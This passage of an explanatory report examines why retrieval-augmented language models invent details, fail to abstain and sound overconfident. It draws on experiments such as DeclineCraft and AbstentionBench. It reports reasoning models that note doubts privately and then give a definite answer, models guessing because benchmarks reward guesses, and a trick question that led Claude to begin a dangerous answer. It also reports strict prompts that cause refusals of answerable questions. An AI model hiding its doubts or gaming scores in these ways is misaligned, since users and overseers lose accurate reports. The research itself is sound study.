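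This step is conjecture, because the experiments used short questions with no search results. The mechanism is also only partly understood. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Filling in the sentence

A model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every candidate, the software picks one (often the most likely), and the model then predicts the next from all the text so far, including the word just picked. A sentence about a speech can include details such as the speaker, date, figure and quotation, and the procedure doesn't require them all to come from the same event.

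Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, showed how a true association can lead to a false answer. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. He lived and worked there for years, but the association can also lead a model to say falsely that he was born there. The researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B and a similar number to Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the error depended on something the model associated with the subject.

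By this test, 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 wrong answers came from such associations. They made up 14% of all its answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct recall, while errors unconnected to the subject looked different. An answer of "six months" would probably be an association error, because the regulator, the rule and the figure do appear together in many documents, and the figure is wrong only for the speech.

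Some invented probabilities show how the answer takes shape. Suppose that the model gives a 70% probability to an opening that leads to "The chair announced", 20% to "I could not find", and 10% to "The chair has not". The software picks the first, and the sentence continues with "a grace period of". The model now computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities:

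probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all words.

Adding 2 to one word's score multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, before the model rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Suppose the retrieved rule and commentary add 2 to the score for "six" and leave the other scores unchanged.

| Next word | From memory alone | With the rule and commentary retrieved |
|---|---|---|
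| six | 40% | 83% |
| twelve | 25% | 7% |
| three | 15% | 4% |
| nine | 10% | 3% |
| all others | 10% | 3% |

The correct word, "nine", drops from 10% to 3% even though no retrieved page denies that the chair said it. These are probabilities of the next word, so 83% for "six" does not mean an 83% chance that the chair announced six months. The model is also unlikely to say it doesn't know, because the words so far are normally followed by a number. To avoid giving one, it would have had to start the sentence differently. Otherwise, it would have to correct itself afterwards.

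Lindsey and colleagues observed something similar when a trick question got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin a dangerous answer. The model usually finished its sentence and refused only at the start of the next one. The comparison is loose, since a safety refusal differs from admitting ignorance, but in both cases the words already written limit what can follow. Reasoning models may do better here because, before they begin the reply, they can write in their intermediate text that no page contains the speech.

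The model fills the other slots the same way, though the most likely candidate may have a much lower probability. If the model gives March a 20% probability as the month of the speech and spreads the rest over the other eleven months, it may still write "in March". The reader cannot tell that the month was a far less certain prediction than the figure.

A word-for-word quotation is the hardest part of an answer to get right. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing the speaker's actual word at each of 20 positions, independently of the others. Its chance of reproducing the whole quotation is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At 99% per word, which might be realistic for a famous line copied across thousands of pages, the chance rises to 82%. A model may therefore quote a historic address accurately but invent most of a sentence from a regulator's speech, with no difference in style between the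 two.

### How memory and retrieved text combine

At each position in the text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that it updates layer by layer. Each layer makes two additions:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update.

Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, including the words of retrieved passages. Feed-forward layers supply much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model turns the result into scores for possible next words.

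In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used this division to study why Llama 2 7B sometimes contradicted retrieved text or added unsupported claims, even when the text was accurate and relevant. They estimated the use of retrieved text by comparing the model's internal state for each generated word with its states for the words an attention head had weighted most heavily. They estimated the use of memory by converting the model's state into next-word predictions just before and after a feed-forward layer and measuring how much the predictions changed.

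In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, faithful answers had higher scores for using retrieved text than unfaithful ones. In unfaithful answers, the later feed-forward layers added more from memory. The heads most closely associated with the errors tended to be copying heads, which carry earlier words forward into the output. More often than not, these heads had found the right text, but the model lost the information later, while generating the answer.

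The researchers then disturbed the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward layers linked to errors, and made the same changes to other heads and layers for comparison. Changing the suspected parts had a much larger effect on how well the model predicted truthful answers. This is good evidence of a causal link in Llama 2 7B, an old and small model by current standards.

ReDeEP concerns cases in which the model had received the right text, so the missing speech is a different problem. In the grace-period example, no retrieved page contains "nine", so even perfect copying heads could not supply it. They could copy "six" from the rule, which could lead to a composite answer without memory overriding anything. This too is conjecture, but if it is right, making a model stick more closely to its retrieved pages would not prevent the error and might make it more likely.

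More recent work suggests that strong memory activity isn't always a sign of trouble. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B write long reports from up to 15 documents, and measured internal activity at the number that identifies each cited source. In both models, the feed-forward layers made larger updates when the citation was correct. Dassen and colleagues conclude that memory can corroborate what the model reads. In the 3B model, the attention and feed-forward updates also pointed in more similar directions for correct citations. In the 8B model, this result depended on the statistical method.

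FACTUM shows that heavy use of memory is not in itself evidence of an error. It does not directly refute ReDeEP, because choosing a source number is a different task from stating a fact, and the two teams measured memory activity differently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reran ReDeEP on a new set of answers. Its results suggest that ReDeEP's memory measure is less informative when a different model wrote the text.

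Models can also err in the opposite direction. *InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on ReDeEP, notes a "shortcut" bias towards retrieved text even when the model's memory contains useful information. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested this with deliberately misleading passages. Accuracy fell from 25.8% with the question alone to 8.1% when the prompt also included the passages. A training method that rewarded the model for keeping to correct memories raised accuracy with the misleading passages to 37.3%.

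The same could happen to a model that had learned the nine-month figure in training. If this memory adds 3 to the score for "nine" in the invented example, while the retrieved pages still add 2 to the score for "six", then "six" remains ahead, by 54% to 37%, because it started with a higher score. But in the test by Walters and colleagues described earlier, the score for the remembered football club sometimes rose above that of the retrieved one in the model's last layers. Whether a model answers from memory or from the retrieved text seems to depend on the model, how well it learned the fact, and how strongly the text suggests an alternative.

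### Why the model cannot reliably say where a detail came from

The additions in the residual stream also explain why a model has no dependable record of its sources. Suppose "six" ends up with a score of 5. The retrieved rule might have contributed 4 and memory 1, or the other way round. The choice of word depends only on the total, and the printed word doesn't show how much each contributed.

Researchers can partly separate the contributions of memory and retrieved pages by recording the model's layers as they run, as Sun and colleagues did, and some trace of those contributions may remain in the model's internal states. A model can also compare a finished sentence with the retrieved pages, which are still in its context. This can show whether a page supports the claim, but not whether the model drew the claim from that page or from memory.

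When a model writes its own citations, it predicts the source number as it predicts the rest of the text, so the citation can be wrong even when the fact is right. Dassen and colleagues illustrate this with a report that correctly gives the standard adult dose of a drug as 100 mg but cites a document that says 10 mg. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues more generally that language models lack a check that separates content they generated themselves from external evidence before it becomes part of an answer. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it fits these citation errors.

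### Typical results

An outdated value is the easiest error to explain. Old figures have had longer to spread, so they dominate both the training data and the search results, even after a recent speech changes one of them. In the grace-period example, memory and retrieval both give "six months", but their agreement does not make it more likely that the chair gave that figure.

A model can also take a detail from a related event. The paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Karpathy was real and from the right field, but he didn't write it. Similarly, when describing a speech, a model might give a figure from the chair's address to the same conference a year earlier, or a promise that a predecessor made. Such an error is hard to spot because a search for the detail will find it, but in connection with a different occasion.

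These experiments provide less direct evidence about invented quotations, since none of them tested quotations from speeches. The closest observed case is the Bielik models' tendency to add false titles to real athletes' careers. A regulator's chair could plausibly say "we want to give firms time to get this right" about almost any rule, so a model that has learned how regulators talk can produce such a line without having seen the speech.

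One sentence can contain all three errors: "Speaking in March, the chair announced a six-month grace period, saying that firms needed 'time to get this right'." The model took the month from last year's conference and the six-month figure from the rule, and it made up the quotation.

Assembled answers are sometimes correct. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on facts they did not appear to have stored, reasoning let the models correctly answer about 5–20% of the questions they had failed, perhaps by inferring the answer from related facts or making an educated guess. If the chair had confirmed the six-month period, the same process would have produced the right figure, even though the model had never seen the speech.

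## How incomplete search results affect the decision to abstain

When a search finds the rule on the grace period but not the chair's speech, a model can say it didn't find the speech or write "The chair announced six months." Experimental results seem to conflict on whether incomplete search results make models more likely to admit what they didn't find. In one experiment, retrieval more than tripled the rate at which models admitted they lacked the answer. In two others, models abstained less often with retrieval than without it. In two small experiments, models whose retrieved text did not contain the answer abstained almost every time.

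### When retrieved text is sufficient

A page can be highly relevant to a question without answering it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave this distinction a formal definition. A question Q and its retrieved text C have sufficient context if and only if

there exists an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

An answer is "plausible" if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it added that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

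By this definition, the rule and the commentary are insufficient for a question about what the chair announced, even though they discuss the same grace period. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so someone can judge the text without knowing the right answer. A newspaper article that misreported the speech as promising eight months would count as sufficient context.

### Experiments in which retrieval reduced abstention

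Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, many of whose questions require combining several facts. They used a language model to classify the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. With retrieval, the share of questions on which the model abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that having any retrieved text may make a model more confident.

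Part of these falls in abstention is desirable, because a model that has found the answer should give it. Every question had an answer, and the figures appear to come from FreshQA, where the retrieved text was sufficient in 77.4% of cases.

Wrong answers are a better measure of harm. Rashtchian and Juan, two of the paper's co-authors, report that Gemma, a smaller open-weight model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no retrieved text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The second figure seems to cover only the questions for which retrieval fell short, which may be harder. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect, but the increase is still very large.

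The larger models answered correctly in roughly 35–62% of cases where the retrieved text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think that memory explains most of this. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. In other cases, the model combined partial information from the text with what it remembered. One question asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses, and the model had to remember which of them had been in the series. A system that abstained whenever its text was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

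The same models abstained more often on a smaller set of 115 hand-labelled examples, chosen to include closely related text that did not answer the question. In the 45% of examples with insufficient context, the five models abstained 50–73% of the time, answered wrongly 15–40% of the time and were right in the rest. How often a model abstains when the retrieved text is insufficient therefore depends heavily on the questions.

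The other experiment in which abstention fell used questions that no search could answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a study from Apple and Duke University, compared nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Half of the 1,188 questions were unanswerable, for one of three reasons. The table shows average results:

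| Questions | Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answers | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| All unanswerable | Abstentions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Answer unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?") | Abstentions | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") | Abstentions | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context ("What is the capital of Georgia?") | Abstentions | 27.7% | 22.0% |

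Search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and lowered abstention by 7 points. The paper's summary reports these as a relative gain of 24.0% and a relative loss of 12.8%.

Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for much of the drop in abstention. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search, while the average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. For most of those eight, search slightly reduced abstention on questions with false premises or missing context but had little effect on questions whose answer nobody knows, where the average was 63.1% without search and 63.5% with it.

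The search results seem to have mattered more than whether the model searched. Xie and colleagues had a language model classify retrieved documents by whether they appeared to support an answer or indicated that the question had none. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained only 16–20% of the time when all the evidence appeared to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when all of it indicated that there was none.

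These were different questions, and some may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Such documents are scarce because people mostly write about what they know. When the team added synthetic ones to the searchable collection, average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the new documents ranked poorly or the others outnumbered them.

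### An experiment in which retrieval increased abstention

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested models on facts that were missing from the searchable documents and, as far as they could establish, from the models' memory. They used the wiki of *Minecraft*, a video game whose developers regularly add items and creatures. The models could search 2,642 pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. Those pages supplied the facts for 700 answerable questions, and 170 pages created after that date supplied the facts for 300 unanswerable ones.

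The team produced the answerable and unanswerable questions in the same way. A language model wrote a short scenario about a player, based on old pages. Software then found passages that matched the scenario, using the old pages for answerable questions and the new pages for unanswerable ones. The model picked a fact from one of these passages and wrote a question about it, and the team added the question to the end of the scenario. A second model checked whether the old pages contained the answer. The team also reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand, replaced 21 malformed ones, and rejected any question with a word such as "new" or "recently" that would hint that the answer was missing.

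To check whether the models had seen the new pages in training, the team asked them the unanswerable questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ended in June 2024, before any of those pages existed, so it must have inferred or guessed its correct answers from older rules of the game. No model with an unpublished cutoff did better, and the team found no evidence that any had learned the new pages.

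Models were instructed to use both the retrieved passages and their own knowledge, and to refuse if neither contained the answer. The team tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Models had no retrieval in the first condition and received five passages from a single search in the second. In the third, they judged whether those five passages were enough and could request up to two more rounds of retrieval.

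| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention rate | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: unsupported answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: answer accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions for which a model said it did not know the answer. One round of retrieval raised this rate significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. Further rounds of retrieval then lowered it significantly in 30 and raised it significantly in none, while adding less than one point to accuracy on the answerable questions.

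Retrieval can help a model abstain even when the results lack the answer. In one question, a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer, four, appears only on a new page. The old pages list every other material (leather, iron, gold and diamond), which makes the absence of copper easier to notice. After one retrieval, Gemma 4 31B responded that the text listed only those materials and did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B confidently answered eight without retrieval but abstained with it.

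Further searching can reverse a correct decision to abstain, as it did with the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cutoff. Asked about its types, GPT-OSS 120B invented three without retrieval and correctly abstained after one search. After further rounds, it found a page about the Magma Cube, an older creature, wrote that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and gave the Magma Cube's three sizes as the answer. The Sulfur Cube has twelve types. This composite answer resembles the one in the grace-period example, because the three sizes are real but belong to something else.

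### Premise denial, reasoning and model size

Without retrieval, models in this experiment denied the premise almost twice as often as they abstained. Even after one retrieval, Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned on wrote that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. It also offered the value for golden armour in case the user had meant that. ChatGPT made the same kind of error when it wrote "That didn't happen" about the capture of Maduro.

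A player who has just seen copper armour in the game will probably notice if the model wrongly denies that it exists. Someone asking whether a regulator has announced anything, or a software agent acting on the reply, may not notice a similar error. Thakur and colleagues therefore counted a denial as a failure even when the model first wrote that it did not know. The prompt didn't warn that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, and the team did not test whether such a warning would reduce denials.

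Reasoning made denials more common. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on lowered the correct abstention rate by an average of 14 points across the 13 models that allowed the choice. The drop was significant for eight models, and none improved significantly. Reasoning changed 372 abstentions to denials and 51 denials to abstentions. Reasoning from memory may make a model more likely to conclude that an item it cannot recall does not exist, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

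With one retrieval, reasoning had almost no effect on average, because six Qwen3 models improved by an average of 11.6 points and the other seven models worsened by the same amount. Reasoning led several models, mostly in the Qwen3 family, to abstain instead of giving unsupported answers.

Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between size and accuracy (1 means the rankings match exactly, 0 that they are unrelated). Neither size nor release date was significantly correlated with the correct abstention rate. With one retrieval, that rate ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which also declined about a fifth of the answerable questions. The sample did not include the largest commercial models or any model released after April 2026, so a correlation could still exist among today's strongest models.

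Some of these findings depend on counting denials as failures. If denials count as abstentions, the average is 49.5% without retrieval, 70.2% with one retrieval and 63.9% with further rounds, so one retrieval still raises the average and further rounds still lower it from there. However, the harm from reasoning disappears, and newer models score better than older ones. Cohere's Command A and the Qwen3.5 family score about the same, at 72.0% and 73.9%. When denials count as failures, Command A acknowledged that it lacked the answer on 69.7% of questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%.

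### Experiments in which models almost always abstained

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) mainly studies the effects of tampering with retrieved text, but two of its control tests bear on abstention. Each test asked a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B 37 different questions about well-known subjects, with some repeated to make 147 runs. The model was right 83.7% of the time and never abstained when told to answer from its own knowledge. It abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from them.

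The model could still produce the answers, but it was following an instruction not to use memory. The instruction also made it less useful when an ordinary search didn't find the answer. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without retrieved text but said "Not enough information" when given retrieved text. On such familiar questions, answering from memory without saying so would often have given the user the right answer.

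Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the chat histories of 50 imaginary users. Some questions were about facts in a user's history, and others were about facts that were not there, such as whether the user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy. The model received five passages from the history and an instruction to say "no, we have not discussed that" if they were not relevant. It responded correctly to 99.0% of the questions about absent facts but only 35.3% of those about facts in the history. The instruction may have suppressed some correct answers, but failed searches could also explain part of the low score.

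Deng also trained the model on each user's history, to store the facts in its weights, and asked the same questions without retrieval. This version correctly answered 73.7% of the questions about facts in the history but only 8.7% of those about absent facts. A similar instruction about absent facts raised the second figure to 53.3%. The instruction worked much better with retrieval than with memory alone, perhaps because the model could detect that the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

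The wording of that instruction would be risky for web search. A chat history is a complete record, so if a good search of it finds nothing, the model can reasonably conclude "we have not discussed that". A web index is not a complete record of what a regulator has said, so the equivalent reply, "the chair has not announced that", would deny the user's premise without enough evidence.

### Why the results differ

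The instruction best explains the near-total abstention. Thakur and colleagues used a prompt from an earlier benchmark to tell models to answer only from the retrieved text, and gave them one passage per question on a sample of the *Minecraft* questions. The models now declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. The passages came from a normal search, so near-total abstention doesn't require off-topic text like Fasolino's. The strict prompt simplifies the decision because the model only has to judge whether the passage contains the answer, not whether its own memory is good enough.

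The models also declined 33–78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5–19% under the usual prompt. Many of these refusals followed the instruction correctly, since the search had returned the passage the question was based on only 46% of the time. A general instruction to admit ignorance is much less effective. Every condition of DeclineCraft included one, but in one condition the models acknowledged the gap only 17.1% of the time.

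How closely passages resemble an answer seems to have a smaller effect. Many of the *Minecraft* scenarios led the search to familiar pages with no information about the missing fact. When the team removed the scenarios from the questions given to ten models, average correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Rewriting queries and reranking results, which are meant to find more relevant passages, lowered average correct abstention for 12 models from 54.7% to 49.8%, although few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant.

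Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the source. Models abstained about as often with a noisy collection of web pages as with current Wikipedia (50.1% and 50.2%), but less often with live web search (46.5%). Incomplete results that come closer to answering the question may therefore make models somewhat more willing to answer. But differences of four to seven percentage points are too small to explain why models abstained in about half of cases in some experiments and in nearly all cases in others.

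The correct abstention rate fell further with more searching. Across 11 models, it averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with additional search rounds. Doubling the passages from one search therefore produced a little under half of the fall seen with additional rounds. The rest could come from the new queries, from still more text (up to 15 passages) or from the way the model checked its results. Before each round, the prompt had the model judge whether the passages were enough to answer the question, not whether it should answer at all. This may have encouraged it to keep searching when information was missing.

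Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini between 0 and 19 search turns. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. Repeated search is nevertheless becoming a product feature. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it responds. This makes sense when the answer is spread across several documents that the system can reach. If the system cannot reach the page it needs, each extra round may only return another result that doesn't answer the question.

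None of this explains why search reduced abstention in Xie and colleagues' experiment, from 54.7% to 47.7%, but increased it in DeclineCraft, where models acknowledged the gap on 17.1% of unanswerable questions without search and 56.4% with one retrieval. The two studies' results differ much more without search than with it.

The kind of question probably explains most of this. Xie and colleagues' questions can often be recognized as unanswerable from their wording alone. A model can tell without searching that tigers don't lay eggs or that the 2030 World Cup has not been played, so searching adds little and may turn up something misleading. But a question about copper horse armour looks ordinary, and the retrieved pages may be the first sign that anything is missing.

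The two studies also score rejected premises differently. DeclineCraft counts it as an error when a model tells a player that copper horse armour does not exist, while the other study counts it as correct when a model tells a user that tigers do not lay eggs. If DeclineCraft counted such denials as abstentions, its abstention rate without retrieval would be 49.5%, close to the other study's figure. Retrieval would still raise it to 70.2%, so the difference in scoring explains only part of the conflict.

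### Which conditions match a missing speech or FAQ

A question about a missing speech looks ordinary, and its premise is true. The search returns pages on the right subject, and the assistant may answer from memory or search again. The DeclineCraft condition with further rounds comes closest to this case. In that condition, models acknowledged the gap in 46.4% of cases, gave an unsupported answer in 36.1%, and denied the premise in 17.5%.

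These percentages may not hold for speeches. Copper horse armour and the Sulfur Cube have unfamiliar names, which may prompt a refusal or denial, while the chair and the rule are familiar. The retrieved rule also states a figure for the grace period the user asked about. Both differences could make an unsupported answer more likely. But the speech might be old enough for the model to have learned it in training, as with many of the questions in Joren and colleagues' tests, so an answer from memory could be right.

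The near-total abstention in the smaller experiments would suit a company that wants an assistant to answer only from its own policy documents and accepts that the assistant will sometimes refuse when it knows the answer. A general assistant under the same instruction would refuse many questions it could have answered correctly.

An event page saying that a transcript will follow would give the model a reason to abstain, but pages that state such a gap are probably rare for speeches. More often, the search returns only the rule and pages about it. Earlier questions in the conversation can also make abstention less likely, as Xie and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini when they placed a series of answerable questions before an unanswerable one. A user who has just received several good answers about the rule may therefore be more likely to get a bad one about the speech.

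FAQ pages pose a further problem because the user may not know that one exists. The question "How long is the grace period?" mentions only the rule, whereas a question about what the chair announced mentions an event that the retrieved pages don't cover. If the search finds the rule, which says six months, but misses an FAQ page that has since changed the answer to nine, the retrieved text still counts as sufficient context. Even a model that always abstained on insufficient context would answer six months.

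## Why the answer carries no warning

Models often sound sure of their answers even after a failed search. Researchers have offered several explanations: benchmarks reward guessing, searching can make a model more confident even when it finds the wrong pages, a missing page produces no error message, and models sometimes leave out problems they did notice. The evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from trivia, maths problems and coding tasks, not speeches or FAQ pages.

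### Measuring overconfidence

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

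The Brier score treats each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 60 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.33. The table compares this with two other ways the model could have stated its confidence in the same answers.

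| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% in every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 95% in the 60 right answers, 10% in the 40 wrong ones | 0.07 | 0.006 |

A model that always states 60% has a perfect ECE, but its users can't tell which answers to check. The model in the last row is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful, because its stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. That ability matters most for a missing speech. Researchers measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

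All these measures need a number, so researchers usually ask the model for one. An ordinary reply has no number, so the user has to judge from the wording.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess for the same reason as a student who gets no marks for a blank answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

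Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model will make some errors after this stage even if every training document is accurate. The proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. A model can act as a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If half of the statements it judges are true and half are random errors, then roughly

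share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged.

The full formula subtracts two terms, which are small when possible wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated. A judge with no information about a fact is wrong half the time, and the formula doubles that rate, so it puts the model's error rate on such facts near 100%. Birthdays are an example because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

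A speech posted on only one page is like a birthday mentioned in only one obituary, but a grace period is easier to guess than a birthday because regulators favour a few round figures.

A finished assistant could say "I don't know", so the proof does not make its errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues blame its reluctance to do so on the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but its scoring guide suggests that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

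Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76, but makes 24 false statements. Expressing doubt about its guesses would not raise its score.

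Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, the expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a 3-point penalty, the model that abstained still scores 70, while the one that guessed scores 76 − 72 = 4. A model that is 60% sure the chair announced six months can expect 0.6 points for giving that answer under the usual scoring, but −0.6 with the 3-point penalty.

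Kalai and colleagues point out that when a model can search, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards it for guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

The argument proves which behaviour scores best, but not how strongly benchmark scores influence training. The paper does not test whether a model trained under different scoring would abstain more. Models compared on much the same benchmarks abstained at very different rates in the *Minecraft* experiment, so developers seem to have considerable freedom over how often their models abstain, despite the incentive.

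### Reasoning training and unspoken doubts

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training gives more direct evidence. In *AbstentionBench*, researchers at Meta tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. The early stages, in which the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between replies, mostly increased abstention. The last stage rewarded answers that software could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and it reduced abstention. This is what Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict.

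The Meta team also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. The figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, but the reasoning model did worse in both pairs.

Some of the questions resemble the problem of the missing speech. The team took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted the information before the final question, which still looked normal but could no longer be answered. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

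The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. In the grace-period example, a model could write in its reasoning that no page contains the speech, then reply that the chair announced six months. A user who sees only the reply would not know about the doubt. However, showing users the doubts would not cleanly separate bad answers from good ones. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also recorded more abstentions on answerable questions, especially with s1.1, whose training encouraged it to stop and criticise its own work.

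*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable maths problems but often fail to abstain from the unsolvable ones. If this also holds for search, part of the problem is getting the model to report what it has already detected.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that reasoning models abstain less. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they tended to do worse at abstaining than ordinary versions. They also wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, but the extra length did not lead them to abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested robot instructions paired with images, including some that were impossible because they referred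 to an object that was not there. Higher reasoning settings reduced abstention in the GPT-5.4 family.

These studies did not test web search. Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* experiment included retrieval, and reasoning had no consistent effect on correct abstention after one retrieval. However, it changed 315 abstentions into denials of the question's premise and only 133 such denials into abstentions.

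### When searching raises confidence

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of how search affects a model's stated confidence. The study used one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which at 3 billion parameters is very small by current standards. It answered factual questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA datasets in three ways: from memory, with a search tool and instructions in the prompt for using it, and with search after reinforcement learning had taught it to use the tool. The researchers then took the questions it got wrong all three ways and averaged its stated confidence in those answers.

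| | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: confidence when wrong | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 15.5% | 0.879 | 18.7% | 0.859 |
| Search, prompt only | 34.3% | 0.901 | 22.4% | 0.911 |
| Search, after reinforcement learning | 43.1% | 0.948 | 27.4% | 0.967 |

The increases in confidence from memory to trained search were statistically significant. Prompting a model to search without training it to raised confidence less, by about 2 points on one dataset and 5 on the other. Part of the larger increase may therefore come from the training, which rewarded correct answers and proper use of the search tool but not honest confidence.

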